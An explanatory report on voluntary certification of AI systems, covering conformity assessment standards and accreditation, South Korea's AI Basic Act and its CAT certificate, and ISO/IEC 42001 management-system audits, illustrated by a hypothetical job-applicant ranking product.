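# Voluntary certification of AI systems before they go on the market: certification bodies, technical standards and the evidence from product safety

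## How conformity assessment works: standards, testers, certifiers and accreditation

Conformity assessment is the checking of a product, process, service, person or organisation against stated requirements. Examples include a laboratory measuring how hot a toaster's casing gets and an auditor reading through a factory's complaint records. Its vocabulary and practices come mostly from manufactured goods, and governments and standards organisations are now applying them to artificial intelligence. The law requires the makers of some AI systems to bring in an outside body before sale. For many other systems this is optional, and voluntary certification means that the maker chooses to pay an independent body to check the system and state in writing that it meets the requirements.

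Suppose a ten-person firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain is thinking of buying it. An employer uploads a job description and four hundred CVs, and the software returns a list with the most promising applicants at the top. Before it signs, the chain would like to know whether the applicants at the top really are better, whether the software marks down women or older people, whether the applicants' data are safe, and whether the answers will still hold after next month's update. A sales demonstration can't settle these questions. The chain cannot see the software's training data and probably employs nobody who could judge them.

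### Who does the checking

The meaning of a claim of conformity depends largely on who checked the product and what they checked. The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020), which sets out the field's basic vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as a "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". A specified requirement is a need or expectation that someone has stated, and it need not be demanding. A firm could state that its software must rank four hundred CVs in under a minute, show that it does, and truthfully announce that the product conforms.

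In self-assessment, or first-party assessment, the firm runs the checks itself. This is cheap, and the people who wrote the software know it best, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result. ISO's definition also covers checks by consultants working on the firm's behalf and under its control, by investors in the product and by those who advertise it. A vendor that hires a consultancy to write up its bias tests and then advertises an "external audit" may therefore be offering self-assessment.

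The supermarket chain could also check the software, for example by running last year's applications through it and comparing the ranking with the hires its recruiters made. This is second-party assessment, which means assessment by someone with a user's interest in the product. ISO also includes consumer organisations and product regulators in this category because they represent users. A large buyer can insist on such a trial, but a small one often cannot. If twenty buyers each run their own trial, they also repeat much of the same work.

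Third-party assessment is done by a body that is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An independent certification body may still lack impartiality because it wants to keep a paying client. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have made this criticism of the EU's AI law, which entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

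### Testing, inspection, certification and accreditation

Testing determines a characteristic of a thing by a set procedure. A laboratory might give the ranking software two thousand pairs of CVs, identical except for the applicant's first name, and measure how far apart it ranks the two CVs in each pair. The result can be a number without a judgement of whether it is acceptable. Inspection involves more judgement. An inspector examines the thing and decides whether it meets detailed requirements or, using professional judgement, general ones. For example, an inspector would decide whether the firm has described its training data "adequately". In an audit, the auditor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements set in advance. Audits are the usual way to assess how an organisation works.

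Certification is a third party's statement that the requirements are met. ISO calls the same statement a declaration when the maker issues it, so "self-certified" is a contradiction in ISO's terms, though it is common in advertising. Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing, inspection or certification body is competent and impartial for a given task. It applies only to the assessor, so the ranking software cannot be accredited. Anyone who calls it "accredited" in a brochure is at best confusing the product with the body that assessed it.

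*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of the German accreditation body DAkkS, explains how these activities fit an AI product. They match a dataset with inspection or testing. For a model they add validation, which means confirming that a claim about an intended use is plausible. They match the organisation behind the system with an audit, and the complete system with product certification, including checks after the certificate is issued. The ranking software would probably need several of these activities at once.

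### One certificate, from application to withdrawal

Suppose the firm seeks a product certificate. The standard ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for bodies that issue such certificates, and the process runs roughly as follows.

The firm applies to a certification body, identifying the product, its version and its intended use, and the body considers whether it has the competence to take the job. The two must also agree on a certification scheme, the set of rules that fixes what the body will assess, against which requirements and by what methods. The scheme's owner may be a government authority, a trade association or the certification body itself. The choice of scheme matters because it limits what the certificate covers. If the firm picks a scheme that covers only data security, it may earn an accurate certificate from which the supermarket chain learns nothing about how the product treats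 women.

The next step is evaluation. According to Kuch and Kirmes, the certification body decides case by case which activities are needed. In this example, they might include inspecting the technical documents, auditing how the firm handles changes and complaints, and some laboratory testing, for which the body may use outside laboratories. The body reports any faults it finds, and the firm can fix them and come back. But the body may not act as the firm's consultant on the fixes, because it would then be assessing its own advice.

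Someone then reviews the evidence and decides whether to certify. ISO/IEC 17065 requires that at least one person who took no part in the evaluation make that decision. The evaluator may have come to like the firm's engineers after weeks of working with them, or may have missed a gap that a fresh reader would see. This safeguard is useful but limited, since the same company may employ both people and pay them from the same client's fee. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, tell certifiers that they must not delegate the review or the decision to an AI system. A certifier that adopts AI elsewhere in its assessments has to notify its accreditation body.

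If the decision is favourable, the certification body issues a certificate that identifies the product, the requirements and the scope. The buyer should read the scope first. The body also keeps a record of the products it has certified, so the buyer can ask the body whether a certificate is genuine and still valid.

Some schemes also require surveillance, in which the certification body repeats some of its checks at intervals after certification. For toasters, this might mean checking a few from the production line. Software is harder to check because the product itself changes. If a firm retrains its model in March, a certificate based on February's model describes something that customers no longer use. The firm has to tell the certification body about changes that may affect conformity, and the body then decides how much to evaluate again. This process depends heavily on the firm's judgement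 of which changes those are.

When a certification body finds a serious fault during surveillance, it can suspend or withdraw the certificate or narrow its scope. The firm must then stop using the certificate in its advertising. Withdrawal does not remove the software from offices already using it, and the firm can keep selling it unless the law requires the certificate for sale.

### Standards for the product and standards for the assessor

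A technical standard is a document agreed in a standards organisation that sets requirements, methods or terms. Two quite different sorts turn up in certification, with confusingly similar numbers. Some standards apply to the thing under assessment. Others apply to the people assessing it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, sorts them into levels. At level 5 are requirements for the product or the organisation, such as ISO 9001 on quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Levels 4 and 3 hold requirements for assessors, the more specialised ones at level 4. Level 1 holds the standard for accreditation bodies. (Level 2 covers the activities for which an assessor can seek accreditation.)

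The standards for assessors that matter most here are these:

| Standard | Who has to meet it | Their task in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Run the test with paired CVs and report the result |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examine the dataset or the documentation and judge it |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Audit how the ten people develop, check and correct their software |
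| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | Bring the evidence together and certify a specified version |
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | Assess whether the laboratory, inspector or certifier is competent |

A certificate issued under ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the organisation's processes, including those for AI, and not any particular product, so the chain should not treat it as an assessment of the ranking software. Similarly, "tested in an ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory" means only that a competent laboratory tested the software, which may still have performed poorly.

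Accreditation is also specific to the task. *News Updates May 2026* (2026), from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, lists inspection under ISO/IEC 17020 and management-system certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 as separate schemes, and being accredited for one does not make a body accredited for the other.

Under both the 2012 and the new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, an accredited inspection need not be a third-party one, so a buyer who cares about the difference has to look up the inspection body's type. The 2012 edition recognised three types, of which only type A was fully independent; a type B body could be a department of the company whose products it inspected. According to European Accreditation, the new edition has only type A and "non-A". It came out on 27 March 2026, and inspection bodies have three years to switch to it, according to UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*. ISO is also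 revising its standard for product certifiers. DIN's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the German edition of the final draft, was open for public comment until 28 October 2026.

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which Jacobs and colleagues describe as a non-profit public authority. Internationally, no inspector sits above the accreditation bodies, so they assess one another and agree to recognise one another's work. Two world associations used to run these agreements, one mainly for laboratories and the other for certifiers. They merged on 1 January 2026 as Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, to which 156 accreditation bodies had gained admission the year before, according to the Spanish accreditation body ENAC. The agreements are largely meant to help trade, since manufacturers do not want to pay for the same test again in every country where they sell. Kuch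 and Kirmes say accreditation is what lets one country accept another's results.

### What each link vouches for

The test report covers the least but is the most precise. It gives the result of a stated procedure, run on a stated version of the software with stated data. If the laboratory used English CVs for warehouse jobs, the report provides little evidence of how the software ranks pharmacists in Quebec.

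Accreditation of the laboratory adds assurance that its staff can carry out the procedure properly. It doesn't establish that the procedure measures what the buyer cares about, and this is the weakest part of conformity assessment for AI. Kuch and Kirmes argue that most of the system needed to certify AI already exists, because product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 is already used for complicated products such as medical electronics. But they say it still lacks agreed measures of bias in a dataset, a threshold beyond which bias is unacceptable, a definition of a "robust" model, and standard procedures for testing any of these. Developers routinely run such tests while building a product, but a test for conformity assessment has to give comparable results when other people run it and when it is used on other systems. Few AI tests do this yet.

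This gap is large enough that two accredited laboratories could choose different measures of bias, apply them correctly, and reach opposite verdicts on the same ranking software. For complex models such as deep neural networks, Kuch and Kirmes accept that assessors must work indirectly, by auditing the maker's management system and monitoring the product in use. That is probably sensible for now, but a certificate may then depend more on how carefully the maker works than on how fairly its software ranks people, which is what the chain wanted to know.

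The certificate is a certification body's assurance that it examined the evidence and found that the product met the listed requirements. ISO states that such an assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". If a rejected applicant sues the chain for discrimination, the certificate may be useful evidence that the chain took care, but any further protection has to come from the contract or a statute.

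Accreditation supports the claim that the certification body has competent staff, rules against conflicts of interest and consistent procedures. The accreditation body bases this on a sample of the certifier's work, and has most likely never opened the file on the ranking software. International recognition extends the claim to other countries. A German buyer can treat the work behind an accredited foreign body's certificate as equivalent, but a product that meets foreign requirements does not necessarily meet German ones.

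### Three senses of "voluntary"

Calling a certification scheme voluntary can mean different things. It may mean that no law requires the product to meet the scheme's requirements. It may mean that the maker can meet a legal requirement without using a particular standard. Or it may mean that the maker can check the product without an outside assessor. Ordinary products combine these kinds of choice freely.

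Electric kettles and gas cookers sold in the EU must both be safe, but only the cooker needs an outside assessment. Neither maker has to follow a particular standard, although following the right one brings a legal presumption that the product complies. The kettle's maker can check the design and production itself and sign a declaration, a procedure that appears in CEN-CENELEC's list of EU assessment procedures as module A, internal production control. The cooker's maker must send the design to a notified body, an assessor that an EU member state has designated for the purpose.

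American law makes some standards compulsory. A chest of drawers sold in the United States must pass the stability tests in ASTM F2057, because drawers that tip over have killed small children. The manufacturer of a chest meant for adults may run those tests itself. Toys must meet ASTM F963, and their makers must have them tested by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. Both documents began as voluntary industry standards, and they remained the same kind of technical document when a law or regulation made them binding.

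All three are voluntary for bicycle locks. No law sets how long a lock must resist bolt cutters. A manufacturer can pay the British scheme Sold Secure to attack its locks and grade them, or it can print "high security" on the packet without testing them. Yet many insurers pay for a stolen bicycle only if the owner used an approved lock, so a manufacturer that skips the test loses those customers. A supermarket chain that bought only certified ranking software would put similar pressure on the ten-person firm without any change in the law.

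Under the EU's AI law, the firm is in roughly the same position as the kettle maker. According to Jacobs and colleagues, high-risk AI systems for employment fall under internal control, so the firm must meet the legal requirements but assesses itself against them, with no notified body involved. It may still buy a certificate from an independent body if it thinks customers will value one. If it then advertises "voluntary certification", the term is accurate because the firm chose to use an independent assessor, but a buyer would be wrong to infer that the legal requirements are voluntary too.

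## South Korea: a law that asks firms to try for certification

In South Korea, the decision to use an outside assessor lies somewhere between free and compulsory. Since 22 January 2026, a company that provides certain kinds of AI there has had a legal duty to try to get them certified first, but no duty to succeed. The duty comes from Article 30 of the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024. (English-language writers often call it the AI Framework Act. Both names translate the same Korean title.)

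### The wording of Article 30

English accounts of the Act differ on which article contains the clause. In the official list of headings from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), Article 30 is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" and Article 31 deals with transparency. *Korea's New AI Law*, by the Brussels trade-policy think tank ECIPE, places the clause in Article 31.

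The Act lets the science ministry support private organisations that verify or certify AI on their own initiative, and help small firms that want to use their services. The law firm DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes this as support for "self-verification and certification by AI-related organisations". The Act does not create a government certificate.

The duty to try applies only to providers of high-impact AI, the Act's category for systems that may significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields. In ECIPE's translation, these providers should "endeavour to obtain inspection and certification in advance". The duty is weak because a firm breaches it only by not trying, and the clause does not say how hard it must try. A provider that asked for a quote, found the price too high and went ahead without a certificate has arguably complied.

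Article 30 also requires public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority to products that have passed verification or certification. They may still buy an uncertified product, provided they gave certified ones priority when making the decision. Private companies have no such duty, although ECIPE describes it as applying to Korean "users".

### When ranking software counts as high-impact

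The Act's definition of high-impact AI lists fields such as energy supply, drinking water, medical devices and school assessment. In the translation by the Georgetown research centre CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list also includes judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". Under that wording, software that ranks job applicants seems clearly to count as high-impact AI.

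Article 33 requires a provider to review whether its product is high-impact before offering it. If the ten-person firm is unsure, it can ask the ministry to confirm. According to The Asia Business Daily, the draft decree of November 2025 required the ministry to consider the field of use, the severity of the risk and the potential harm to fundamental rights, then reply within 30 days. This confirmation may be the most useful service in the Act for a firm with no lawyer, since most of the other duties depend on whether the product is high-impact.

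The ministry's guideline is much narrower than the statute. The law professor Park (2026) reports in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that for recruitment the guideline counts only "fully automated hiring", so systems that leave a person in the decision mostly fall outside the category. The ministry has said that few uses currently qualify apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 and above (cars that need no human driver, at least on certain routes). Even for those cars, the decree waives some or all of the provider's duties if the maker complies with the transport laws.

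So whether the ranking software is high-impact depends on how its customers use it. It probably isn't if the supermarket's recruiters read all 400 CVs and use the ranking as a second opinion, but it probably is if the chain sets a cut-off and the system sends rejections to everyone below it. Usually, a recruiter will probably read the top 20 CVs and never open the other 380. A person then chooses the winner, but the software has in effect rejected almost everyone else, and it is hard to say whether that is "fully automated".

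The firm has to answer this question before the sale, when it may not know how the chain will use the product. It could limit that use in the contract, for example by forbidding automatic rejection. It should be cautious about relying on the guideline because, as Park points out, the ministry's guidelines do not bind the courts. A judge could instead apply the wording of the Act, which mentions employment but not full automation.

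### The duties that bind without a certificate

If the software is high-impact, Article 34 requires the firm to have a risk management plan, a plan for explaining results, measures to protect users, human oversight, and documents showing that it has done all this. The explanation plan has to cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. The draft decree would also require the firm to post the main points on its website, with the name and contact details of the person in charge of overseeing the system, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. All these duties still apply if the firm has a certificate, or if it tried and failed to get one.

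The penalties are small. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* puts the maximum administrative fine at 30 million won, or about $21,000. Skipping certification is not among the breaches it lists as leading to a fine, nor among those the ministry can investigate. The table compares the main duties of a provider of high-impact AI.

| Article | What the provider has to do | Force | Penalty for ignoring it |
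|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Get verification or certification beforehand | Must try | None |
| 31 | Tell users beforehand that the product runs on high-impact AI | Must do | Fine |
| 33 | Review whether the product is high-impact | Must do; asking the ministry is optional | Not on the list of fines |
| 34 | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide oversight, keep records | Must do | Corrective order, then a fine for disobeying it |
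| 35 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights | Must try | None |

For now, even the law's binding duties are weakly enforced. The Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year for fines, so firms will face none before late January 2027. DigitalToday's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds that during this period the ministry will investigate only exceptional cases, those involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage.

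Article 34 protects "users", which the ministry reads to mean whoever receives the product. Park considers a case almost identical to that of the ranking software, in which a developer sells a hiring tool to a company that uses it on an applicant. Under the EU's AI law, the developer and the hiring company both have duties towards the applicant. Under the Korean Act as the ministry reads it, the developer has duties towards the hiring company, and the applicant is mostly outside the scheme. The law firm Shin & Kim likewise notes that the Act excludes users from regulation. The supermarket chain therefore has no duties under Article 34, even though it decides whom to reject. Under a ministry guideline, the ten-person firm should try to compensate the chain if something goes wrong.

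Park thinks this gets the problem backwards, since a company buying software can protect itself by contract and a job applicant cannot. That seems right, at least for a buyer as large as a supermarket chain. The ministry's guideline recommends that providers also consider affected people, but Park doubts that the statute supports that recommendation.

### An impact assessment with the same incentive

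Article 35 is the only part of the high-impact rules about affected people. A provider must try to assess in advance how its product affects people's fundamental rights, taking particular account of groups who are vulnerable to AI. Public bodies that intend to use high-impact AI must "give priority consideration" to products that have been through such an assessment. As with certification, the state doesn't punish a firm for skipping the assessment, but may prefer a competitor that did one.

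An impact assessment may be only a self-assessment, and it does not certify the product, but it covers the right question, which is how the ranking affects the people it ranks. Park objects that the seller is badly placed to answer, because it has no contact with those people and has to imagine how customers will use the product. A ten-person firm could measure whether its software ranks women lower on a set of test CVs, but it could not know that one customer uses the ranking to fill night shifts and another to choose managers.

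A separate Korean law will require public bodies to carry out AI impact assessments themselves from 28 February 2027. A seller's assessment may be more useful after that date, because officials could use it as a draft for their own.

### What the CAT certificate covers

A Korean firm would most naturally try for the Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT) from the Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the country's standards body for information technology. Press accounts describe its ownership differently. According to The Asia Business Daily's *FortytwoMaru, First in Korea to Obtain AI Reliability Certification*, the science ministry and TTA operate it together. Yun (2026), in *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, calls it private and self-regulatory. Both describe it as voluntary.

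The underlying standard, "Requirements to enhancing trustworthiness for AI systems", is older than the Act. The ministry and TTA adopted it on 6 December 2023. The law firm's briefing *국내 최초 인공지능 신뢰성 단체표준 제정* (Shin & Kim, 2023) describes it as Korea's first association standard on AI trustworthiness, meaning a standard adopted by an industry body rather than a national or international standard. It covers the whole life of a system, from planning the service and collecting data to deployment and monitoring. It draws on the government's 2020 ethics standards and a series of sector-specific development guides.

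TTA's general guide has 67 verification items. The American standards agency NIST (2024) has published a table matching each of them to its own framework for managing AI risks. A Korean firm that has prepared for either the guide or the framework can use the table to see how much of the other it has already covered.

In November 2024, LLM42, from the start-up FortyTwoMaru, became the first large language model to earn the certificate. The evaluation covered 11 requirements, among them accountability, safety, transparency and respect for diversity. Respect for diversity is the closest of these to what the supermarket chain wants to know about the ranking software. The company's announcement, as The Asia Business Daily reported it, describes an evaluation of whether governance, transparency and accountability are in place, but it gives no error rates or measurements of bias. If the ten-person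 firm showed the chain a CAT certificate, the chain would still need to ask for the test results.

In July 2026 the telecoms company KT obtained the second version of the certificate, CAT 2.0, for a language model with 32 billion parameters. An earlier model in the same series already had a certificate, and Yun presents the pair as "continuous verification". That description is generous, because certifying two models differs from surveillance of one model while customers use it.

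TTA also gives the CAT mark to organisations. In May 2026 it certified the Gyeonggi provincial government's system for managing its use of AI, the first award in that category. DigitalToday reports that the reviewers used the international standard ISO/IEC 38507 and looked at decision-making, data use, organisational culture, compliance and risk management. Buyers therefore have to check whether a CAT mark covers an AI system, such as a language model, or the way an organisation manages AI.

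None of these announcements gives the number of certificates TTA has issued or applicants it has rejected. The number of rejections would be more useful, because a certificate doesn't help buyers choose between applicants if every applicant gets one.

TTA's several roles make this harder to judge. Lee and Kim explain in *TTA Artificial Intelligence Based Technology Project Group Standardization Trends and Strategy* that the association adopts its own standards at assemblies held twice a year. It also certifies products against those standards, and the ministry had it draft the guideline on the Article 34 duties. This helps firms in practice, since a firm that prepares for the certificate has probably done much of the work the law requires. However, if the requirements turned out to be too easy, TTA would have to find fault with its own standard.

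### A certificate from accredited laboratories

The trade ministry has backed a different kind of AI certificate, which it designed mainly for exporters. In June 2023 it helped set up a forum on certifying industrial AI. A year later the forum announced its first certification, which the Korea Testing Laboratory had given to a system that uses cameras to find surface defects. The system came from Hyundai AutoEver, part of the Hyundai car group. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai AutoEver Awarded Korea's First Industrial AI Certification*, the forum by then had six accredited laboratories that could assess products against six AI standards.

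Accreditation is central to the plan because the trade ministry wants Korean companies to be able to use their Korean certificates to get certified abroad without repeating the tests. The ministry was still working on this in 2024 and said it would strengthen cooperation with overseas certifiers.

Defect detection also suits laboratory testing unusually well. A panel either has a scratch or it doesn't, so testers can show the system a few thousand panels and count the scratches it misses. They can't score a ranking of job applicants the same way, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. A laboratory could still run the test with paired CVs, but there is no agreed pass mark. The ten-person firm would therefore probably find it easier to apply for CAT, though the supermarket chain would learn more from an accredited test of the firm's software, if one existed.

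### Public purchasing: AI that is certified, and AI that is merely AI

Korean public bodies buying software now have several reasons to prefer one product over another, and some are unrelated to whether the AI is safe.

Since 21 July 2026, an amended Article 16 of the Act has required state bodies to give priority to AI products and services when they buy goods or commission work. Under the draft decree of May 2026, an industry association with a statutory role would decide which products qualify by confirming that they apply AI technology. The ministry could add other products by public notice. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) tells suppliers that this confirmation will be a central requirement in public purchasing and advises them to get it in good time.

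The confirmation establishes that a product contains AI. A machine-learning system that ranked every woman below every man would qualify. The confirmation is meant to promote the industry, which is a legitimate aim, but a supplier could easily put "government-confirmed AI product" in a brochure beside a real safety certificate, and many readers would not notice the difference.

TTA's older GS ("Good Software") certification, which evaluates functions, reliability and security, may matter more in practice. The journalist Park Jung-Soo (2026) reports in *Plateer Co., Ltd. Earns GS Certification Grade 1* that products with the top grade already get priority in public purchasing, and that an AI platform from the company Plateer earned that grade in July 2026. The ten-person firm could seek GS certification even if its software is not high-impact. The preference in Article 30 applies only when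 a public body wants high-impact AI, and very few products count as high-impact under the ministry's narrow reading.

### Whether a duty to try changes anything

The government openly defends its light approach, citing a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". Industry groups have mostly asked for even less regulation. In October 2025, the Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the ministry not to make outside certification or verification compulsory. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours technology-led growth, criticised even the Act as it stood for broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers".

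There is a decent argument for caution about certification in particular, because tests for bias and robustness are still immature. If certification were compulsory, every provider would have to pay for assessments that may not measure much. Start-ups told researchers that they were unprepared for the Act as it stood. Requiring firms only to try for certification also gives certifiers time to gain experience with willing customers before anyone depends on their assessments.

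Four Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, had campaigned for a stricter law, closer to the EU's, with bans on some uses of AI. The day after the Act took effect, they accused it in a statement of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. The legal scholar 양 (Yang, 2025) judges more mildly in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* that the Act mixes European and American models but leans towards promoting industry. Bizhankook, a Korean business news site, cites critics who find the verification frameworks still vague. This vagueness is a practical problem for Article 30, because a firm is unlikely to pay for a certificate to win public contracts unless it knows that public buyers will accept it.

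Critics of the certification clause have the stronger argument so far. The clause has no penalty, and under the ministry's narrow definition it applies to few products. The certificates that companies have announced are weak evidence that the clause has had any effect. FortyTwoMaru got its certificate before the National Assembly passed the Act, and KT was selling to businesses that care about reliability, so both had commercial reasons to get certified even without Article 30.

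The purchasing preference could still do some good, because governments buy a lot of software and a supplier that loses a contract for lack of a certificate will probably get one next time. But the ten-person firm has almost no reason to buy a CAT certificate unless its customer, a supermarket chain, asks for one. The chain has no duty to prefer certified products, and the firm's software falls outside the high-impact category as long as recruiters make the decisions.

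The presidential council on AI strategy, of which Park is a member, has told the ministry to prepare amendments to the Act. These would make "affected persons" the protected group and divide duties more clearly between developers, distributors and the companies that use AI. The ministry has formed a task force, though Park is unsure how much of the proposal will reach the final bill. Park would also replace the ministry's list of provider duties with international industry standards and move the impact assessment to the organisations that use the AI, starting with public bodies.

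## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation that makes the AI

The Gyeonggi provincial government earned its Korean mark for the way it manages AI. Organisations anywhere can seek a similar certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an "AI management system", which is a way of running an organisation rather than a piece of software. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), an identical Indian edition, defines a management system as the elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving those objectives. In a ten-person firm, this might consist of a folder of documents, a calendar of tests and meetings, and staff who generally follow both.

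### What the standard requires

Any organisation that provides or uses AI can apply the standard, so both the supermarket chain and the firm that sells it the ranking software could seek a certificate. The firm first sets the scope, which could include the ranking software but leave out the chatbot on its website. Its managers then adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what.

The firm next carries out a risk assessment to work out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. For example, the model may have learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. A separate impact assessment focuses on the people the software affects, here mainly the applicants. The firm then chooses controls (measures to deal with the risks) and compares them with a reference list in the standard's Annex A. It records in a "statement of applicability" which controls it uses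 and why it left out the others.

After that the firm has to monitor how well all this works, audit itself, report the results to its managers and correct what falls short. It also has to find the cause of each fault, so that the same fault doesn't return in the next release. The internal audit is awkward for a firm of ten people, since whoever checks the model builders' work probably helped with it. The firm can hire an outside auditor, but not the body that will certify it.

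The standard has no pass mark for accuracy and no test for bias, and its introduction says that it "avoids specific guidance on management processes". A hospital, a bank and a ten-person start-up can therefore all use it, but the organisation seeking the certificate must make the difficult judgements itself. Adams of the British Standards Institution reports in *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* that early adopters find AI risks more subjective than other business risks.

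### From application to renewal

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from the Indian accreditation body NABCB, reproduces the rules that certifiers follow. The first audit has two stages.

In stage 1 the auditors read the firm's documents and decide whether the firm is ready for the rest of the audit. Before the audit, the firm must tell the certification body about any confidential material it intends to withhold, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors cannot do their work without that material, the audit doesn't go ahead.

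Stage 2 usually takes place on site, though certifiers may do some of it remotely if they have analysed the risks. The auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records. They check that the management system works and must also "confirm that the client adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures". They look at only a sample of the evidence and must tell the firm so. They might ask for the bias test from March and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it. The rules do not require them to test the software themselves, for example by running two thousand pairs of CVs through it.

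A failure to meet a requirement is called a nonconformity. If the firm skipped its bias test before one release, the auditors would probably call that minor, and the certifier could grant the certificate once it had accepted a plan to fix the problem. If the firm's policy promises bias tests and nobody has ever run one, the nonconformity is probably major. The certifier must then verify the correction before it grants a certificate, and if it can't do so within six months, it has to repeat stage 2. As with a product certificate, the auditors may not suggest how to fix a nonconformity, and people who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

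The certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within twelve months of the certification decision. It reviews complaints, changes, the firm's internal audits and how the firm dealt with earlier nonconformities. This audit need not cover the whole management system, and if the lead auditor is satisfied, the certificate can continue without another independent decision. Renewal in the third year requires an audit of the whole system. A firm that refuses these audits faces suspension of its certificate.

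### Rules for the certifiers

Until July 2025, no published international standard dealt specifically with certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers had only the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds requirements specific to this certification.

To join an audit team, an auditor needs an education equivalent to university level, four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and some recent auditing experience. One year of AI work is not much preparation for judging whether a firm has understood the weaknesses of its own model. ISO/IEC 42006 partly makes up for this by requiring the team as a whole to know about bias, data quality and machine learning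 methods, and to be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed. Lead auditors normally need experience alongside someone who has carried out three audits to ISO/IEC 42001. For a transition period of up to two years, experience with information security audits can count instead, because otherwise hardly anyone would have qualified.

The certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not do their internal audits, even if it calls them "inspections". Its staff may teach a public course if they give only generic information.

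ISO/IEC 42006 also has a method for calculating how long an audit must take. A certifier can divide the time among its auditors but cannot reduce the total, and it must add time where needed to evaluate how each nonconformity was corrected. This may be the most useful rule in the document, because certifiers compete on price and the easiest way to lower it is to shorten the audit.

### How the Indian accreditation body checks

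NABCB's checklist, dated April 2026, lists the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 in red beside those of ISO/IEC 17021-1. For each clause, the certifier names its own document that deals with the requirement. For example, it would cite its procedure for appointing auditors for the rule on four years' experience. NABCB's assessors then read the documents, mark "yes" or "no" and add comments. The form has space for two rounds of replies.

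At this point NABCB knows that the certifier has a suitable procedure. It finds out whether the auditors are competent by other means, such as sending its own staff to watch them at a client's office, which the rules allow. The checklist covers independence and record-keeping thoroughly, but a certifier could satisfy every line of it without measuring how an AI system performs.

### Who holds the certificates

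There seems to be no reliable official total for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO surveys management-system certificates every year and, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), counts those issued by certifiers that IAF's member accreditation bodies have accredited. For ISO/IEC 27001, the older information security standard, GlobalSTD's *Information Security Management Systems 2024 Certificate Statistics* (2025) even lists the leading countries and industries.

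Individual companies are more open about their certificates. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced an accredited certificate in November 2024 and describes itself as the first major cloud provider to do so. The certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI training, also lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and the security firm Darktrace as holders, and attributes the demand mainly to suppliers wanting to stand out when they bid for contracts. If the ten-person firm built its ranking software on Bedrock, it could truthfully mention AWS's certificate in a brochure, but AWS's auditors would have had no reason to examine how the firm ranks applicants.

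The supply of accredited certifiers is growing too. BSI, the British certifier, gained accreditation from the American body ANAB in 2026. It was already accredited by the British and Dutch bodies.

A certificate's scope can be narrower than a buyer expects. The certificate that the Danish software company Auditdata (2026) obtained in April 2026 covers its use of AI to support the development, operation and improvement of its products, and in consulting and internal work. A customer would have to ask whether that scope includes an AI feature inside a product. As ISO/IEC 42006 requires, the certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products. So the ten-person firm may announce on its website that its management system is certified, but it may not put the certifier's mark on the screen where recruiters read the ranking, because they would take it as a judgement on the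 software.

### A valid certificate and a bad ranking

Suppose the firm's risk assessment correctly identifies discrimination against women as a risk. The firm sets an objective that, in a list of 400, a woman should rank on average no more than 40 places below a man with an identical CV. It tests this before every release, finds an average gap of 35 places, files the report and discusses it at the quarterly meeting. The auditors recommend certification because they find a sensible procedure that everyone follows and an objective that the firm has met.

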